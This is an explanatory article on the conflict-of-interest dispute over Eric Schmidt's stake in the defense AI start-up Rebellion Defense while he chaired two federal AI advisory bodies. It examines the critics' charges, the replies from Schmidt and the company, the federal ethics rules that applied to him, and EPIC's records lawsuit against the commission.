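# Eric Schmidt's investment in Rebellion Defense and the conflict-of-interest dispute

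## Schmidt's advisory posts and his stake in Rebellion Defense

In July 2019 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, invested in Rebellion Defense, a new Washington company that planned to sell artificial intelligence software to the US military. At the time he chaired two federal bodies that advised the government on adopting such software. Critics called this a conflict of interest. In The New York Times' *‘I Could Solve Most of Your Problems’* (2020), Schmidt responded that he had followed the rules and had not pressed the Defense Department to buy from the company.

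### Two bodies that gave advice

The older of the two was the Defense Innovation Board (DIB), a civilian board that advises the Secretary of Defense on technology and management. Ash Carter, Barack Obama's last defense secretary, announced the board and named Schmidt its chair on March 2, 2016. Schmidt was then executive chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company. By his own account, he first turned Carter down because he was busy and had no military background, but Carter persuaded him. The two men were to choose the other members together.

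According to the Department of Defense's *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook* (2016), the board's job was to give the department's leaders "independent advice" on things Silicon Valley companies did well, such as rapid prototyping, data analysis and the use of cloud applications. It could not advise on military operations or strategy, and it had no power to buy anything.

The chairmanship did give Schmidt access. He toured about 100 bases, The New York Times reported, and offered his opinions freely. At an Air Force facility in Qatar in 2016, he found officers planning the flights of refueling tankers on a whiteboard, which took them eight hours. Afterward he and others at the Defense Department worked with a technology company, Pivotal, to get the officers software for the job. This single case came three years before Rebellion existed, but it suggests that a remark by the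 chairman could lead quite directly to the military getting a supplier's product. Most of the board's work had less effect. The same article describes few of the recommendations Schmidt helped produce as having been adopted by the Pentagon.

The second body was the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary commission that Congress created in the 2018 defense policy law for fiscal year 2019. The NSCAI described its task as "to make recommendations to the President and Congress" on developing AI for national security and defense. Like the first body, it could only give advice, though its readers included the people who write the Pentagon's budget.

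According to the trade publication Inside Defense, the Pentagon chose two of the commission's 15 members, the Commerce Department chose one, and senior members of congressional committees chose the other 12. Mac Thornberry, a Texas Republican who then chaired the House Armed Services Committee, chose Schmidt and announced the choice in November 2018. NSCAI's *Final Report* lists Schmidt as chair and Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, as vice chair.

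Other members also had commercial interests in the subject. Andy Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, Safra Catz was chief executive of Oracle, Eric Horvitz directed Microsoft's research labs and Andrew Moore had just taken over AI at Google Cloud. Those jobs, like Schmidt's ties to Google, were public knowledge, so whoever made the appointments could consider them. But Schmidt acquired his interest in Rebellion, then a new company, about eight months after Thornberry chose him in November 2018, so nobody could have considered it at the time of his appointment.

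ExecutiveGov, a news site on the federal government, reported in September 2020 that Mark Sirangelo, a former space executive, had succeeded Schmidt as chair of the DIB. Schmidt's four-year term had expired, as had those of several other members. His other post was on the NSCAI, which was due to dissolve on October 1, 2021, according to Leishman (2021) in *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October; Robert Work Quoted*.

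### The company and its pitch

Chris Lynch, Nicole Camarillo and Oliver Lewis founded Rebellion Defense in July 2019, according to Built In's *Rebellion Defense*, a profile on a recruitment site. Lynch had left the Pentagon three months earlier. Defense Secretary Ash Carter had hired him in 2015 to start the Defense Digital Service, a small unit that brought in software engineers from private companies for short tours. Camarillo had been chief strategist at US Army Cyber Command. Lewis had been deputy director of the British government's digital service, according to Nextgov's *Defense Tech Startup Led by Former Government Leaders Reaches $1 Billion Valuation* (2021).

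Schmidt had admired Lynch's unit for some time. In April 2018 he told Congress that it should grow to hundreds of people, according to the journalist Jonathan Guyer, who investigated Rebellion for The American Prospect. Guyer also found that Carter, who had brought both Lynch and Schmidt in to work with the Pentagon, later advised Rebellion, which Lynch ran and Schmidt had invested in.

Guyer quotes slides for investors in which the founders called the company "a modern day Manhattan Project" and "an unconstrained 'Project Maven.'" Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, used AI to identify objects such as vehicles and people in drone footage. Google worked on it under contract. More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest, and in June 2018 the company said it would not renew the contract.

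The constraint was that workers objected, and Rebellion meant to hire engineers who wanted to do military work. Schmidt told The New York Times that he had encouraged the Pentagon to pursue Maven, though he had no part in choosing Google. Guyer also quotes him predicting that people would found technology companies "more in alignment with the mission and values of the military," a description that closely fitted Rebellion.

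Early descriptions of the company's planned products are broad. The slides described three planned "labs": AI for the military and the police, protection for large data systems, and an antivirus product. Vox's *Inside the chaos at Washington’s most connected military tech startup* (2022), also by Guyer, adds software to make satellite images easier to read and a pilot product called Iris, which was supposed to give an overall view of a battlefield and automate some decisions. Nextgov reported that by the fall of 2021 the three areas had become battlespace awareness, autonomous mission execution and cyber-readiness.

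One venture capitalist, who spoke to Guyer anonymously, thought the pitch was weak. In his view, the founders had no new product and were selling their knowledge of the Pentagon and their relationships with senior officers. The slides described the founders' recent experience of the Pentagon and Congress as a "substantial head start" over other young companies trying to sell to the government.

In Defense One's *Pentagon’s Former Top Hacker Wants His Startup to Inject Some Silicon Valley*, an interview from September 2019, Lynch described defense sales as Rebellion's primary business and commercial products as a possibility for later. This matters for the dispute because it meant Rebellion's prospects depended on how quickly the Pentagon adopted AI. Schmidt still held $5.3 billion of Alphabet shares in 2020, far more than he can have had in Rebellion, but Alphabet makes most of its money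 from advertising, and a slightly faster or slower pace of adoption would have little effect on it.

### The money

Rebellion raised $63 million in 2019, which according to Guyer was $13 million more than the founders had first hoped for. Two venture capital firms, Venrock and Schmidt's own Innovation Endeavors, led the investment. Founders Fund, which Peter Thiel co-founded, and James Murdoch's Lupa Systems also took part. By 2020, Schmidt had invested millions of dollars in more than half a dozen defense start-ups, personally and through his firm.

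The next round was much bigger. Axios' *Rebellion Defense raises $150 million at $1 billion valuation* (2021) came out on September 15, 2021, and other outlets soon gave the valuation more exactly as $1.15 billion. The company then had about 160 employees. Insight Partners and Venrock led the round, according to FedScoop's *Rebellion Defense military tech startup valued at $1B*, and Innovation Endeavors was among the firms that joined them. (Vox in one place dates this round to 2022, but elsewhere in the same article has the money in hand by 2021, which agrees with the reports from the time.)

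### How long the posts and the stake overlapped

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Carter names Schmidt chair of the DIB | Department of Defense |
| November 2018 | Thornberry announces Schmidt's appointment to the NSCAI | Inside Defense |
| April 2019 | Lynch leaves the Defense Digital Service | Defense One |
| June 2019 | Schmidt leaves Alphabet's board | The New York Times |
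| July 2019 | Rebellion starts up; Schmidt's first investment | Built In; The New York Times |
| By September 2019 | Schmidt sits on Rebellion's board; Innovation Endeavors is a lead investor | Defense One |
| September 2020 | Schmidt's term as DIB chair ends | ExecutiveGov |
| September 15, 2021 | News of the $150 million round | Axios |
| October 1, 2021 | The NSCAI dissolves | Leishman |

Schmidt held an interest in Rebellion while chairing both advisory bodies for about 14 months, from July 2019 to September 2020. He then chaired only the NSCAI for roughly another year. In total, his stake overlapped with his time on the commission for 26 or 27 months, depending on the day in July 2019 when he invested, which is not public.

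He sat on the company's board for nearly the same period. Lynch mentioned the board seat in the September 2019 interview, so it overlapped with the DIB post for about a year and with the NSCAI post for at least two. The company did not hide that he held both roles. Guyer found that Rebellion's website had biographies of the other key people, while the link beside Schmidt's photograph led to his DIB profile.

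The 2021 round also falls within the overlap, since Axios reported the $150 million as already raised 16 days before the commission closed. Schmidt was therefore still advising Congress and the President on military AI when investors valued a company he partly owned at more than $1 billion. His firm, Innovation Endeavors, also added to its stake in that round.

Accounts differ on who made the first investment. The New York Times reports that Schmidt invested a month after he left Google's board and that his venture firm, Innovation Endeavors, put in more money later. Guyer reports in The American Prospect that the firm was the investor that month. The firm was already a lead investor by September 2019, so if Schmidt did invest first with his own money, the firm followed within about two months. Whose money it was affects how much Schmidt stood to gain. He would keep all the profit on a personal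 holding, but his share of the profit on a holding through the firm would depend on how much of the firm's fund belonged to him.

The size of the stake is also not public. Press reports give totals for each round and a valuation for the whole company, but not what Schmidt or Innovation Endeavors paid or owned. At the reported valuation of $1.15 billion, each one percent of Rebellion was worth $11.5 million on paper, though an investor would receive that amount only if a buyer later paid it.

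Schmidt's connection with the company outlasted both posts. On May 15, 2023, he signed a disclosure form for a House committee on China, where he was to testify as chair of a charity, the Special Competitive Studies Project. Witnesses are asked to name any organization with an interest in the hearing's subject that they serve as a fiduciary, which here includes directors, officers and advisors. In *Witness Disclosure Requirement*, Schmidt replied that he was "a director, officer, or advisor" of companies in many industries and named four, including Rebellion Defense. He did not specify which role he held there, so the form does not prove that he was still on the board. He also mentioned "numerous investments," some held indirectly through funds managed by others, but gave no amounts.

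By then the company's leadership was changing. Ben FitzGerald, an investor since 2019 and a former partner at Lupa Systems, became executive chair that month, and Rebellion Defense (2023) announced in December that he would take over as chief executive in January 2024, after what it called a strategic restructuring. The business has since moved far from its original pitch. In August 2026 the Rebellion Defense website carried the name Rebellion Industries and a message from a different founder and chief executive, Shu Chowdhury. It advertised a miniature radar for protecting data centers and other critical infrastructure from drones.

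## The charge of a conflict, and the replies of Schmidt and the company

The press noticed Schmidt's seat on Rebellion's board within weeks of the company's start. *How Amazon and Silicon Valley Seduced the Pentagon* by Bandler, Tsui and Burke (2019), a long investigation for Fortune and the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, mentioned it in a single parenthesis near the end in August 2019. The article was mainly about Amazon but also described an earlier dispute over Schmidt.

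An earlier ethics dispute involving Schmidt concerned Google and began in 2017, two years before Rebellion existed. Roma Laster, the Pentagon employee responsible for keeping the DIB's members within the ethics rules, questioned the freedom that Jim Mattis, then defense secretary, had reportedly given Schmidt to visit bases and talk to officials. Schmidt was still executive chairman of Google's parent company, and she worried that the Pentagon would seem to be giving some of its suppliers an unfair advantage. She also wrote a memo about a briefing at which Schmidt heard that Amazon handled a project's data and asked whether the officials had considered other cloud providers. By her account, Schmidt threatened to go over her head to Mattis. The department removed her from the board's work that November and denied the grievance she filed.

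The argument over Rebellion itself began in May 2020, when The New York Times reported on Schmidt's investments alongside his positions. It also reported the concern of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit group that was suing the NSCAI for its records. Guyer's article in The American Prospect had been published by January 20, 2021, when EPIC (2021) drew attention to it. In October 2022, CNBC and the technology news site Protocol covered Schmidt's AI investments in general, not only Rebellion.

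Over those years critics made three charges. One was that Schmidt's advice to adopt AI made his own holdings more valuable. Another was that his posts gave Rebellion access and standing that a new company would otherwise have lacked. The most serious was that he could use the posts to steer purchases to Rebellion. Schmidt and his defenders mostly answered the charge about purchases, which has the least evidence behind it.

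### Advice that could make his holdings more valuable

John Davisson, a lawyer at EPIC, told Guyer that Schmidt had "many, many financial incentives" to get federal agencies to adopt AI aggressively. By this argument, Schmidt would have had a conflict even if he never mentioned Rebellion to anyone in government, because the spending he urged would raise the value of any company that sold AI to the Pentagon, including one he partly owned.

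EPIC later applied the same reasoning to the whole commission. In *Playing Both Sides*, EPIC lawyer Winters (2022) pointed out that its members included executives of Google, Oracle and Amazon, which regularly compete for defense contracts and stood to profit from the commission's recommendations. Winters called Schmidt "an early and substantial investor" in Rebellion and listed his other interests, including the AI company Abacus.AI and a 20% stake in the hedge fund D. E. Shaw. The list also includes Sandbox AQ, a company spun out of Alphabet, but Northrop (2022), in *The Bridge Builder*, a profile of Schmidt for The Wire China, dates that investment to 2022, after the commission had closed.

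CNBC found that over 50 investments in AI companies took place while Schmidt chaired the NSCAI, according to *Eric Schmidt*, a commentary in Scoop. Walter Shaub of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the situation "absolutely a conflict of interest." CNBC also reported that it had found no sign that Schmidt broke a rule. This does not contradict Shaub, since a person can have a conflict of interest without breaking a rule.

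The count of 50 shows how widely Schmidt was invested in the field he was advising on, but not how much he stood to gain. Many AI companies sell little or nothing to the government, so a change in Pentagon policy would hardly affect them. Rebellion is probably a better example for the critics than most of the 50, because defense sales were its main business.

In reply to this charge, Schmidt told The New York Times in 2020 that he had followed the rules. Two years later a spokesperson told Northrop that it was "unfortunate" that successful executives who volunteer their time and "follow all conflict of interest rules" come under attack from people with "negative agendas." When asked about conflicts of interest, the spokesperson said in a second statement that Schmidt's "charitable efforts" complied with all legal and ethical requirements, although the questions were largely about his investments.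 In July 2023 a spokesperson told the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, that Schmidt had "fully complied with all necessary disclosure requirements," according to the group's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act*. That investigation raised the same question about his holdings in relation to subsidies for the semiconductor industry.

According to these statements, Schmidt was allowed to have the holdings and give the advice, but they contain no denial that his holdings could gain from that advice.

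A better defense is that Schmidt held these views long before he invested in Rebellion. In 2016 he told a four-star general, "You absolutely suck at machine learning," according to Tech Brew's *Eric Schmidt Is De Facto Liaison Between Defense and Tech* (2020), which summarizes a New York Times report. Three people who knew of the conversation told Bandler and colleagues that he warned Mattis at a private lunch in June 2017 that Google's lead over China in AI had shrunk from five years to six months. The stake in Rebellion can't explain advice he was already giving two or three years earlier. He may well have invested in Rebellion because he believed what he was telling the Pentagon. Gary Rieschel, a venture capitalist who worked with Schmidt on a policy group about China, told Northrop that he was "100 percent sincere."

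This defense has limits. Schmidt was chairman of Alphabet in 2016 and 2017, so he also had a stake when he gave his earlier advice. A sincere adviser can still be slower to notice weak points in advice he profits from, and some specialists thought the commission's case had weak points. Jeffrey Ding, a researcher at Stanford who follows Chinese AI, told Northrop in 2022 that the commission exaggerated how close China was to overtaking the United States, and that there was "an incentive to trump up China's AI capabilities." In the interview he didn't connect that incentive to Schmidt's investments.

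Schmidt said that his business experience shaped his advice. In *Emerging Technologies and Defense*, his written testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee in February 2021, he said that he was speaking in a personal capacity, but that his views drew on leading the NSCAI and the DIB and on his work in philanthropy and "in the private sector." In that sentence he named his philanthropic organization, Schmidt Futures, but no company in which he had invested. He then made recommendations for the Pentagon.

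The complaint about missing disclosure continued after Schmidt left his government posts. In December 2022, he and Robert Work, his former vice chair at the NSCAI, published an article in The Atlantic on how the United States could regain its military lead in technology. Responsible Statecraft's *AI weapons investors get an undisclosed advertorial in the Atlantic* (2022) objected that the magazine had not told readers that both men had a financial stake in the policies they recommended. Schmidt was by then a private citizen, so the objection was about what readers should know. Work, whose word matters to the defense of the commission, also had interests in the field as chairman of a company that sold AI for national security.

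### Access and standing for the company

Three current and former defense officials told Bandler and colleagues that the access Schmidt had through his seat on the DIB was unheard of for executives or directors of companies that sell to the government. Keeping such people at a distance is meant to prevent bribery and improper influence, and to stop one supplier from learning things that its competitors can't. The Pentagon replied that Schmidt's privileges under Mattis were "no more and no less" than under Carter. A spokesperson for Mattis said that all the board's members needed full access to do their job.

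The officials were talking about Schmidt's position at Google. But within about two months of leaving Alphabet's board, he was on Rebellion's. He was again a director of a company that wanted the Pentagon's business, and he had another year left as chair of the DIB. The press reports don't describe him using any base visit or briefing from that year on Rebellion's behalf, so the charge is based on how his position could have let him help the company.

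Guyer gave more weight to the link from Rebellion's website to Schmidt's DIB profile. To Guyer, the link suggested that there was "no firewall" between Schmidt's government work and his private business, though one could also read it as disclosure. Either way, Rebellion was presenting one of the best-known technology executives to potential customers and recruits through his Pentagon post. The link is fair evidence that the company thought the post was good for its image, but weak evidence about what Schmidt did in meetings.

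Schmidt was close to the people in charge of military AI. In November 2019 he moderated a discussion at an NSCAI conference between Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, and Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. According to Northrop, Schmidt called them "two close friends of mine," joked that he worked with and for both, and added that he wanted to disclose his conflict of interest. Shanahan later told Guyer that Schmidt was "a mentor to us."

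The conflict in the joke was Schmidt's tie to Google, where he was still a technical advisor. Neither Guyer nor Northrop reports that he mentioned Rebellion, although he had been on its board for at least two months and Shanahan's center was an obvious potential customer for a company selling AI to the military.

Guyer opened his article with the teams that President-elect Joe Biden named in November 2020 to prepare his administration to take over the federal agencies. Two members worked for Rebellion, a company little more than a year old with only 85 employees listed on LinkedIn. Two others worked for Amazon, one for Google and none for the large defense contractors.

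Guyer's conclusion that Schmidt was "on all sides of all transactions" goes further than the facts support. Of the two appointees, only the engineer Victor Garcia worked on the Defense Department. The other, David Holmes, helped with the Education Department and the Social Security Administration, neither of which Rebellion was founded to serve. Guyer doesn't report that Schmidt had anything to do with either appointment. Schmidt had left the DIB two months earlier, and he had another route to Biden's circle, having spoken at a campaign fundraiser that September.

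The two executives whom Guyer quoted on the appointments both had reasons to be hostile. Luther Lowe, who called them "eyebrow-raising to say the least," ran public policy for Yelp, a longtime critic of Google. Ken Glueck, who found them odd, was an executive vice president of Oracle, which competed with Google and also had a grievance connected to Rebellion through Lynch. While still at the Pentagon, Lynch had led the plan to move the department's computing to a single cloud provider under a contract worth up to $10 billion. Oracle was eliminated from the bidding, sued and lost. Bandler and colleagues write that much of what the press had learned about that contract came from investigations by Oracle and its lawyers. The two men's surprise may have been genuine, but their comments add little to the public record of the appointments.

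It is also hard to say how much of Rebellion's access came from Schmidt, because Lynch and his colleagues could have gotten plenty of meetings without him. As a Pentagon official, Lynch had a written statement of support from Mattis and full access to the secretary's front office. The company's early executives included Robert Daigle, who had run the Pentagon office that assesses the cost of weapons and other programs, and Tony Ierardi, a retired lieutenant general who had done similar work for the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In early August 2019, according to a person familiar with the matter, Lynch and Daigle visited the office of at least one senator to argue for the single-cloud plan.

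Guyer reports that in 2020 Rebellion also paid for a task force at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The task force urged intelligence agencies to use machine learning more, and one of its co-chairs was Avril Haines, who later became Biden's director of national intelligence. The think tank said it stood behind its scholars' independence. Guyer writes that Rebellion won government awards partly because of such research, but doesn't trace any award to it. Rebellion's funding of the task force didn't depend on Schmidt's posts.

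Lynch responded in The New York Times that Schmidt advised the company only on hiring and growth. This is plausible, since Schmidt had helped to build one of the largest companies in the world and Rebellion was recruiting quickly. But the description is broad, and advice on growth at Rebellion could hardly avoid how to sell more to the Pentagon. As chief executive, Lynch also had reason to describe the role modestly. His statement doesn't address the benefit of having Schmidt's name and title on the website, which Rebellion would have had even if Schmidt had given no advice.

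### Steering purchases to Rebellion

An opinion article in Fortune (2022) made this charge most bluntly, accusing Schmidt of "busily working to garner defense contracts" for companies in which he had "a vested interest." The reporters who looked into his affairs were more careful. Northrop noted in June 2022 that Schmidt was on Rebellion's board and that the company had won Air Force work, but wrote that there was "no evidence" of special treatment for any company in which he had invested. Guyer describes Rebellion's contracts and connections at length but does not identify a purchase in which Schmidt intervened.

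Schmidt told The New York Times that he had not urged the Defense Department to buy from Rebellion. This denial is specific enough that an email or a witness could disprove it, and none of the press reports from the following two years contradicts it. But it does not cover other ways an adviser can help a company, such as recommending the type of product it sells or introducing its founders to the right official.

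Two people who had worked with Schmidt defended his conduct in government. One of them, Josh Marcuse, a former director of the DIB, called him "scrupulous and diligent" in The New York Times. Marcuse's judgment deserves some weight because he was in a position to know how Schmidt behaved on the board, but he was not neutral. He had helped to run the body whose integrity was in question, and he had since moved to Google, in whose parent company Schmidt still held billions of dollars of shares.

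Robert Work, speaking for the NSCAI, said in a statement to Guyer that its members collectively watched for potential conflicts at their meetings and kept the conversation away from "improper discussions of particular commercial interests." A spokesperson for the Special Competitive Studies Project, the charity Schmidt set up to continue the commission's work, later told Northrop that the commissioners generally avoided talking about individual companies or contracts and would recuse themselves if they believed they had a conflict. Both statements came from people with ties to Schmidt. Work had been his deputy on the commission and joined the charity's board of advisors, and the spokesperson represented the charity.

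Still, the arrangement they describe could have worked quite well against favoritism. Commissioners from Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft would have noticed if the chair had started to promote a Google product, and they had good reason to object. It would have worked less well against favoritism toward a small start-up that didn't compete with their companies, and it couldn't cover what Schmidt said to officials outside the meetings. It also wouldn't have done much about the more general charge. Every technology company represented on the commission could gain if the government spent more on AI, so none had a commercial reason to complain when the commission recommended it.

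Guyer did find one minor purchase, unrelated to Rebellion, that favored a company in which Schmidt had a large stake. The NSCAI used Gmail and kept its reports on Google Drive. A spokesperson replied that the staff had chosen Google's products, which the government had already approved, "without any input" from Schmidt.

Schmidt declined to be interviewed by Bandler and colleagues, and through spokespeople he declined to talk to Guyer. Rebellion would not comment to Guyer on the record or let him interview its staff. Guyer's investigation, the fullest of the company, therefore contains no answer from Schmidt or Rebellion to its main points. The statements from Schmidt and Lynch in The New York Times predate it by more than half a year.

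### The case for advisers from industry

Schmidt's defenders also argued that a body like the NSCAI is useless without people who know the industry. The charity's spokesperson told Northrop that Congress and the executive branch ask people like Schmidt for advice because of their expertise, and that it is then up to elected members and officials to hear all sides and decide. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a former defense official, said that the government can't "hermetically seal" itself off from private interests. He wanted it to be careful about the rules, but not so careful that it would "drive off people like Eric Schmidt." Bateman had recently asked Schmidt to write the foreword to a report.

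The commission's membership supports part of this argument. Besides executives from the big technology companies, it included Gilman Louie, a venture capitalist, and Chris Darby, who ran In-Q-Tel, an investment firm backed by the CIA. The officials and members of Congress who chose them clearly wanted people from the industry. But EPIC's list of members also includes the president of Dakota State University, the head of a research institute in Florida and an AI specialist from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Technical knowledge was therefore available from people who did not work mainly for a company that stood to gain, and one of them could have been chair.

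EPIC's position was closer to Bateman's than the tone of the dispute suggests. Davisson told Northrop that his group was "not opposed" to getting recommendations from industry. He objected that industry had been "steering the ship," and that one person with a vested interest controlled too much of federal AI policy. EPIC was a party to the dispute, having named Schmidt as a defendant in its lawsuit, and it supplied much of the criticism in the press. Davisson is the main critic in Guyer's article and a prominent one in Northrop's. But EPIC wasn't competing with Schmidt for business, as Oracle was with Google.

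Elsa Kania of the Center for a New American Security, who had contributed to an initiative Schmidt funded, described "an inherent tension" between the need for specialized expertise and the possibility that industry concerns are behind the advice. Jack Poulson, who had resigned from Google over its business in China and now ran the watchdog group Tech Inquiry, told Northrop that he kept hearing people say movement between government and industry was a good thing, but had never heard how they proposed to deal with the conflicts of interest.

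## What the ethics rules required and what the public could see

Federal law allowed Schmidt to own part of Rebellion while he chaired both bodies. Without written permission, however, he could not legally advise the government to buy from the company, and he probably could not give some kinds of advice about the software it sold. Outsiders can't easily judge whether he kept to those limits because the most useful records are confidential.

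### The rules for a part-time official

Schmidt was a special government employee, a category for people who serve the executive branch temporarily, paid or unpaid, for up to 130 days in any 365. The Pentagon gives this status to all members of its advisory committees, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's (2022) letter to Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin. Schmidt had the same status at the NSCAI, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China’s AI Industry*.

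Some ethics laws don't apply to such people. For instance, they may accept outside pay for their government work, which is a crime for most federal employees. But the main conflict-of-interest statute, section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, does apply to them.

The process starts with a standard form, the U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *Confidential Financial Disclosure Report* (2020), on which officials list their financial interests so that their agency can spot conflicts with their duties. The government does not give the completed form to outsiders unless a law authorizes it, so an ethics official may know about a holding that the public does not. For example, according to Warren's letter, Schmidt told the government about his investment in Beacon, a logistics company that uses AI, but the press did not connect it with his government work until 2022.

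Section 208 makes it a crime for officials to take part "personally and substantially" in a "particular matter" in which they know they have a financial interest. Giving advice counts as taking part, so the statute applies even to officials with no authority over purchases. Warren said the penalties were up to five years in prison, or a civil fine of up to $110,107 for each violation.

Officials must also treat the interests of certain people and organizations as their own, including those of a spouse, a general partner and any organization they serve as a director. Once Schmidt was on Rebellion's board, anything the company stood to gain counted as his interest, even if he had owned no shares, so it matters little whether he or his venture firm made the first investment. He might not have known about some companies held by funds that other people managed for him, but as a director he knew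 about Rebellion.

An official with such an interest can sell it or recuse, which means not participating in the matter. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009), officials can tell a supervisor about a recusal orally and usually don't have to put anything in writing. Under a Pentagon guide that Warren cites, committee members also sign a statement disqualifying themselves from particular matters that may affect the interests they have disclosed. The statement is a general commitment, so it would not show which discussions a member later left.

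The remaining option is a waiver, which the appointing official must grant in writing before the adviser takes any part in the matter. Any federal employee can receive one type if their interest is too small to be likely to affect their work. The other type is only for members of advisory committees, and the official must certify that the government's need for the person outweighs the potential conflict. The official may consider how unusual the person's qualifications are and how hard it would be to find someone similar without the conflict. Schmidt would have had a reasonable case on both points. Anyone can ask the agency for a copy of a waiver, but the agency may black out parts of it.

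A waiver can cover future interests only if it describes them specifically enough, so one granted when Schmidt joined either body could hardly have covered his later investment in Rebellion. He would probably have needed a new waiver after July 2019 to give advice that directly affected the company.

### No exemption for shares in a private company

The regulations exempt some interests that are too small or remote to matter, but none of the exemptions covers Schmidt's stake. Under the 2009 edition, an official could work on a particular matter while owning up to $15,000 of stock in the companies involved, or up to $25,000 in any one company if the matter affected a whole class of companies. Both limits applied only to publicly traded stock and certain government securities, and Rebellion was privately held. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021), in force during Schmidt's last year at the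 NSCAI, had the same sections on exemptions. Another exemption covers diversified mutual funds, but those are registered investment companies, which venture capital funds normally are not.

Another exemption lets advisory committee members who work in the industry they advise on take part in matters that affect their employer only as one of a class of companies. The exemption covers their job but not any stock they own in the employer. According to the Department of Health and Human Services' *Ethics Training for Special Government Employees*, it also requires a real employment relationship, which excludes some consulting work. The exemption would not cover Schmidt's shares, and it probably would not cover a seat on the board.

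One example in the regulations is close to Schmidt's situation. An engineer at a large defense contractor joins a Pentagon committee developing ideas for the next laser-guided missiles. Several companies, including the engineer's employer, could work on the missiles. The engineer owns $20,000 of the employer's stock, so must stay out of committee matters affecting the company unless a waiver or another exemption applies. An exemption for small holdings might have helped the engineer if the stake had been smaller, but Rebellion's shares could not qualify for it because they were private.

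The special waiver and the employment exemption also apply only to outside advisory bodies covered by the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA). In early 2020 the government argued in court that FACA did not cover the NSCAI. If that had been right, the commission's members could not have used either provision.

### Three pieces of advice

Schmidt needed a waiver only if his advice concerned a particular matter, which has to focus on specific people or companies, or on a "discrete and identifiable class" of them. Broad policy that affects a large and varied group does not count. The regulations' examples of broad policy include putting more resources into prosecuting white-collar crime and recommending ways to keep the economy growing. Advice to spend more on AI research might also be broad policy.

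The NSCAI recommended doubling federal spending on AI research and development, to $32 billion a year by 2026. The money would go to universities, government laboratories and companies in many industries, so this advice is probably too broad to be a particular matter. Schmidt could very likely endorse it without recusing himself or getting a waiver.

If Schmidt advised the Pentagon to buy more software of the type Rebellion sells, whether that advice counted as a "particular matter" would depend on how narrow it was. Under the regulations, a safety rule for every employer in the country is not a particular matter, but a rule only for meatpacking plants is. Advice to buy more commercial software could benefit almost any software company, so it is closer to the rule for all employers. Advice to buy AI that gives commanders a single picture of the battlefield would benefit far fewer companies,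 so it is closer to the rule for meatpacking plants.

Schmidt could still have argued that even the narrower advice had no "direct and predictable effect" on Rebellion, which section 208 also requires. The company would gain only if the Pentagon accepted the advice, found the money and then chose Rebellion over its competitors. This argument is serious if dozens of companies could do the work, but much weaker if only two or three could, and the missile example suggests that the effect can still be direct and predictable when there are several capable companies. The narrower advice probably required recusal or a waiver.

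If Schmidt told the Pentagon to buy from Rebellion, the ethics rules clearly applied, because a contract with a named company is a particular matter. The size of the gain is irrelevant. Even an informal recommendation could be a crime if it played a significant part in the decision. In The New York Times, Schmidt denied telling the Pentagon to buy from the company.

Under the statute, whether advice is legal depends on how closely it focuses on the adviser's interest, not on how much the adviser stands to gain. An investor with stakes in many AI companies could easily make more from a large increase in federal spending than from a small contract for one of them, yet only advice on the contract is likely to be illegal. Schmidt could therefore have followed every rule, as he said he did, and still have had the financial incentives that EPIC's John Davisson described.

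### A conflict and the appearance of one

Officials can also appear to have a conflict without having one under section 208. In another of the regulations' examples, a Justice Department lawyer is working on a case against several companies, and the lawyer's spouse has a salaried job at one of them. If the case is unlikely to affect the spouse's job or pay, the lawyer has no financial interest in it, but must still consider whether people would reasonably doubt the lawyer's impartiality.

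The rule on appearances, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Impartiality in Performing Official Duties*, mainly covers matters involving specific parties. It would be relevant if Schmidt had dealt with a purchase from a company close to him, but it hardly applies to general advice on AI spending. If an official has a valid waiver and follows its terms, the government treats the question of appearances as settled, though the public may still have doubts, especially if it has never seen the waiver.

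Walter Shaub applied a broader standard when he called Schmidt's situation a conflict of interest. In comments carried by Common Dreams (2024), he said that if you lead such a commission, you "really shouldn't also be dipping your hand in the pot" by investing in AI. He suggested Schmidt could at least have told the public about his AI investments or released his full disclosure report. The law required neither step, but either would have let people weigh the commission's advice with his interests in mind.

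### EPIC's lawsuit

The NSCAI showed the public very little of its work in its first year. It held five full meetings between March 2019 and January 2020, all closed, and received more than 100 briefings. Schmidt was already on Rebellion's board for at least the last two meetings, in October and January.

EPIC began asking for records and access to meetings in February 2019, and sued that September. It relied on the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and FACA. FOIA lets anyone request records that an agency already has. FACA requires an advisory committee to announce its meetings, open them to the public and make its records available without waiting for a request.

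The government first argued that the commission was not an agency under FOIA. Judge Trevor McFadden rejected that argument on December 3 in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He compared the government's invitation not to read the law literally to "a stranger offering candy to a child," a line that EPIC's *VICTORY* (2019) quoted.

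The government then argued that if the commission was an agency, it could not also be an advisory committee. McFadden rejected that too, holding in a second ruling on June 1, 2020, that the commission had to obey both laws (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2020). The commission then held public meetings and approved its final report at one of them on March 1, 2021.

The lawsuit also produced thousands of pages of records. EPIC lists 14 releases by the commission between January 2020 and February 2021, which included agendas, working papers, outside presentations and emails from Schmidt and four other commissioners. EPIC wrote that Schmidt's emails showed how close he was to members of Congress. Its summaries mention no email in which he promoted Rebellion, though EPIC had good reason to publicize one. This is only modest evidence in his favor, because the releases contained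 redactions and wouldn't include conversations or messages from his private accounts.

EPIC asked for all the members' financial disclosures but did not get them. In a letter of November 30, 2020, the NSCAI (2020) replied that it was releasing 59 records and withholding in full 17 others, which totaled 155 pages. According to the accompanying records, Schmidt's disclosure was 38 pages long. Guyer found that most commissioners' forms were 7 to 11 pages long, and Winters confirmed that the commission had withheld Schmidt's in full. The House, by contrast, published the 2023 witness form on which Schmidt named Rebellion.

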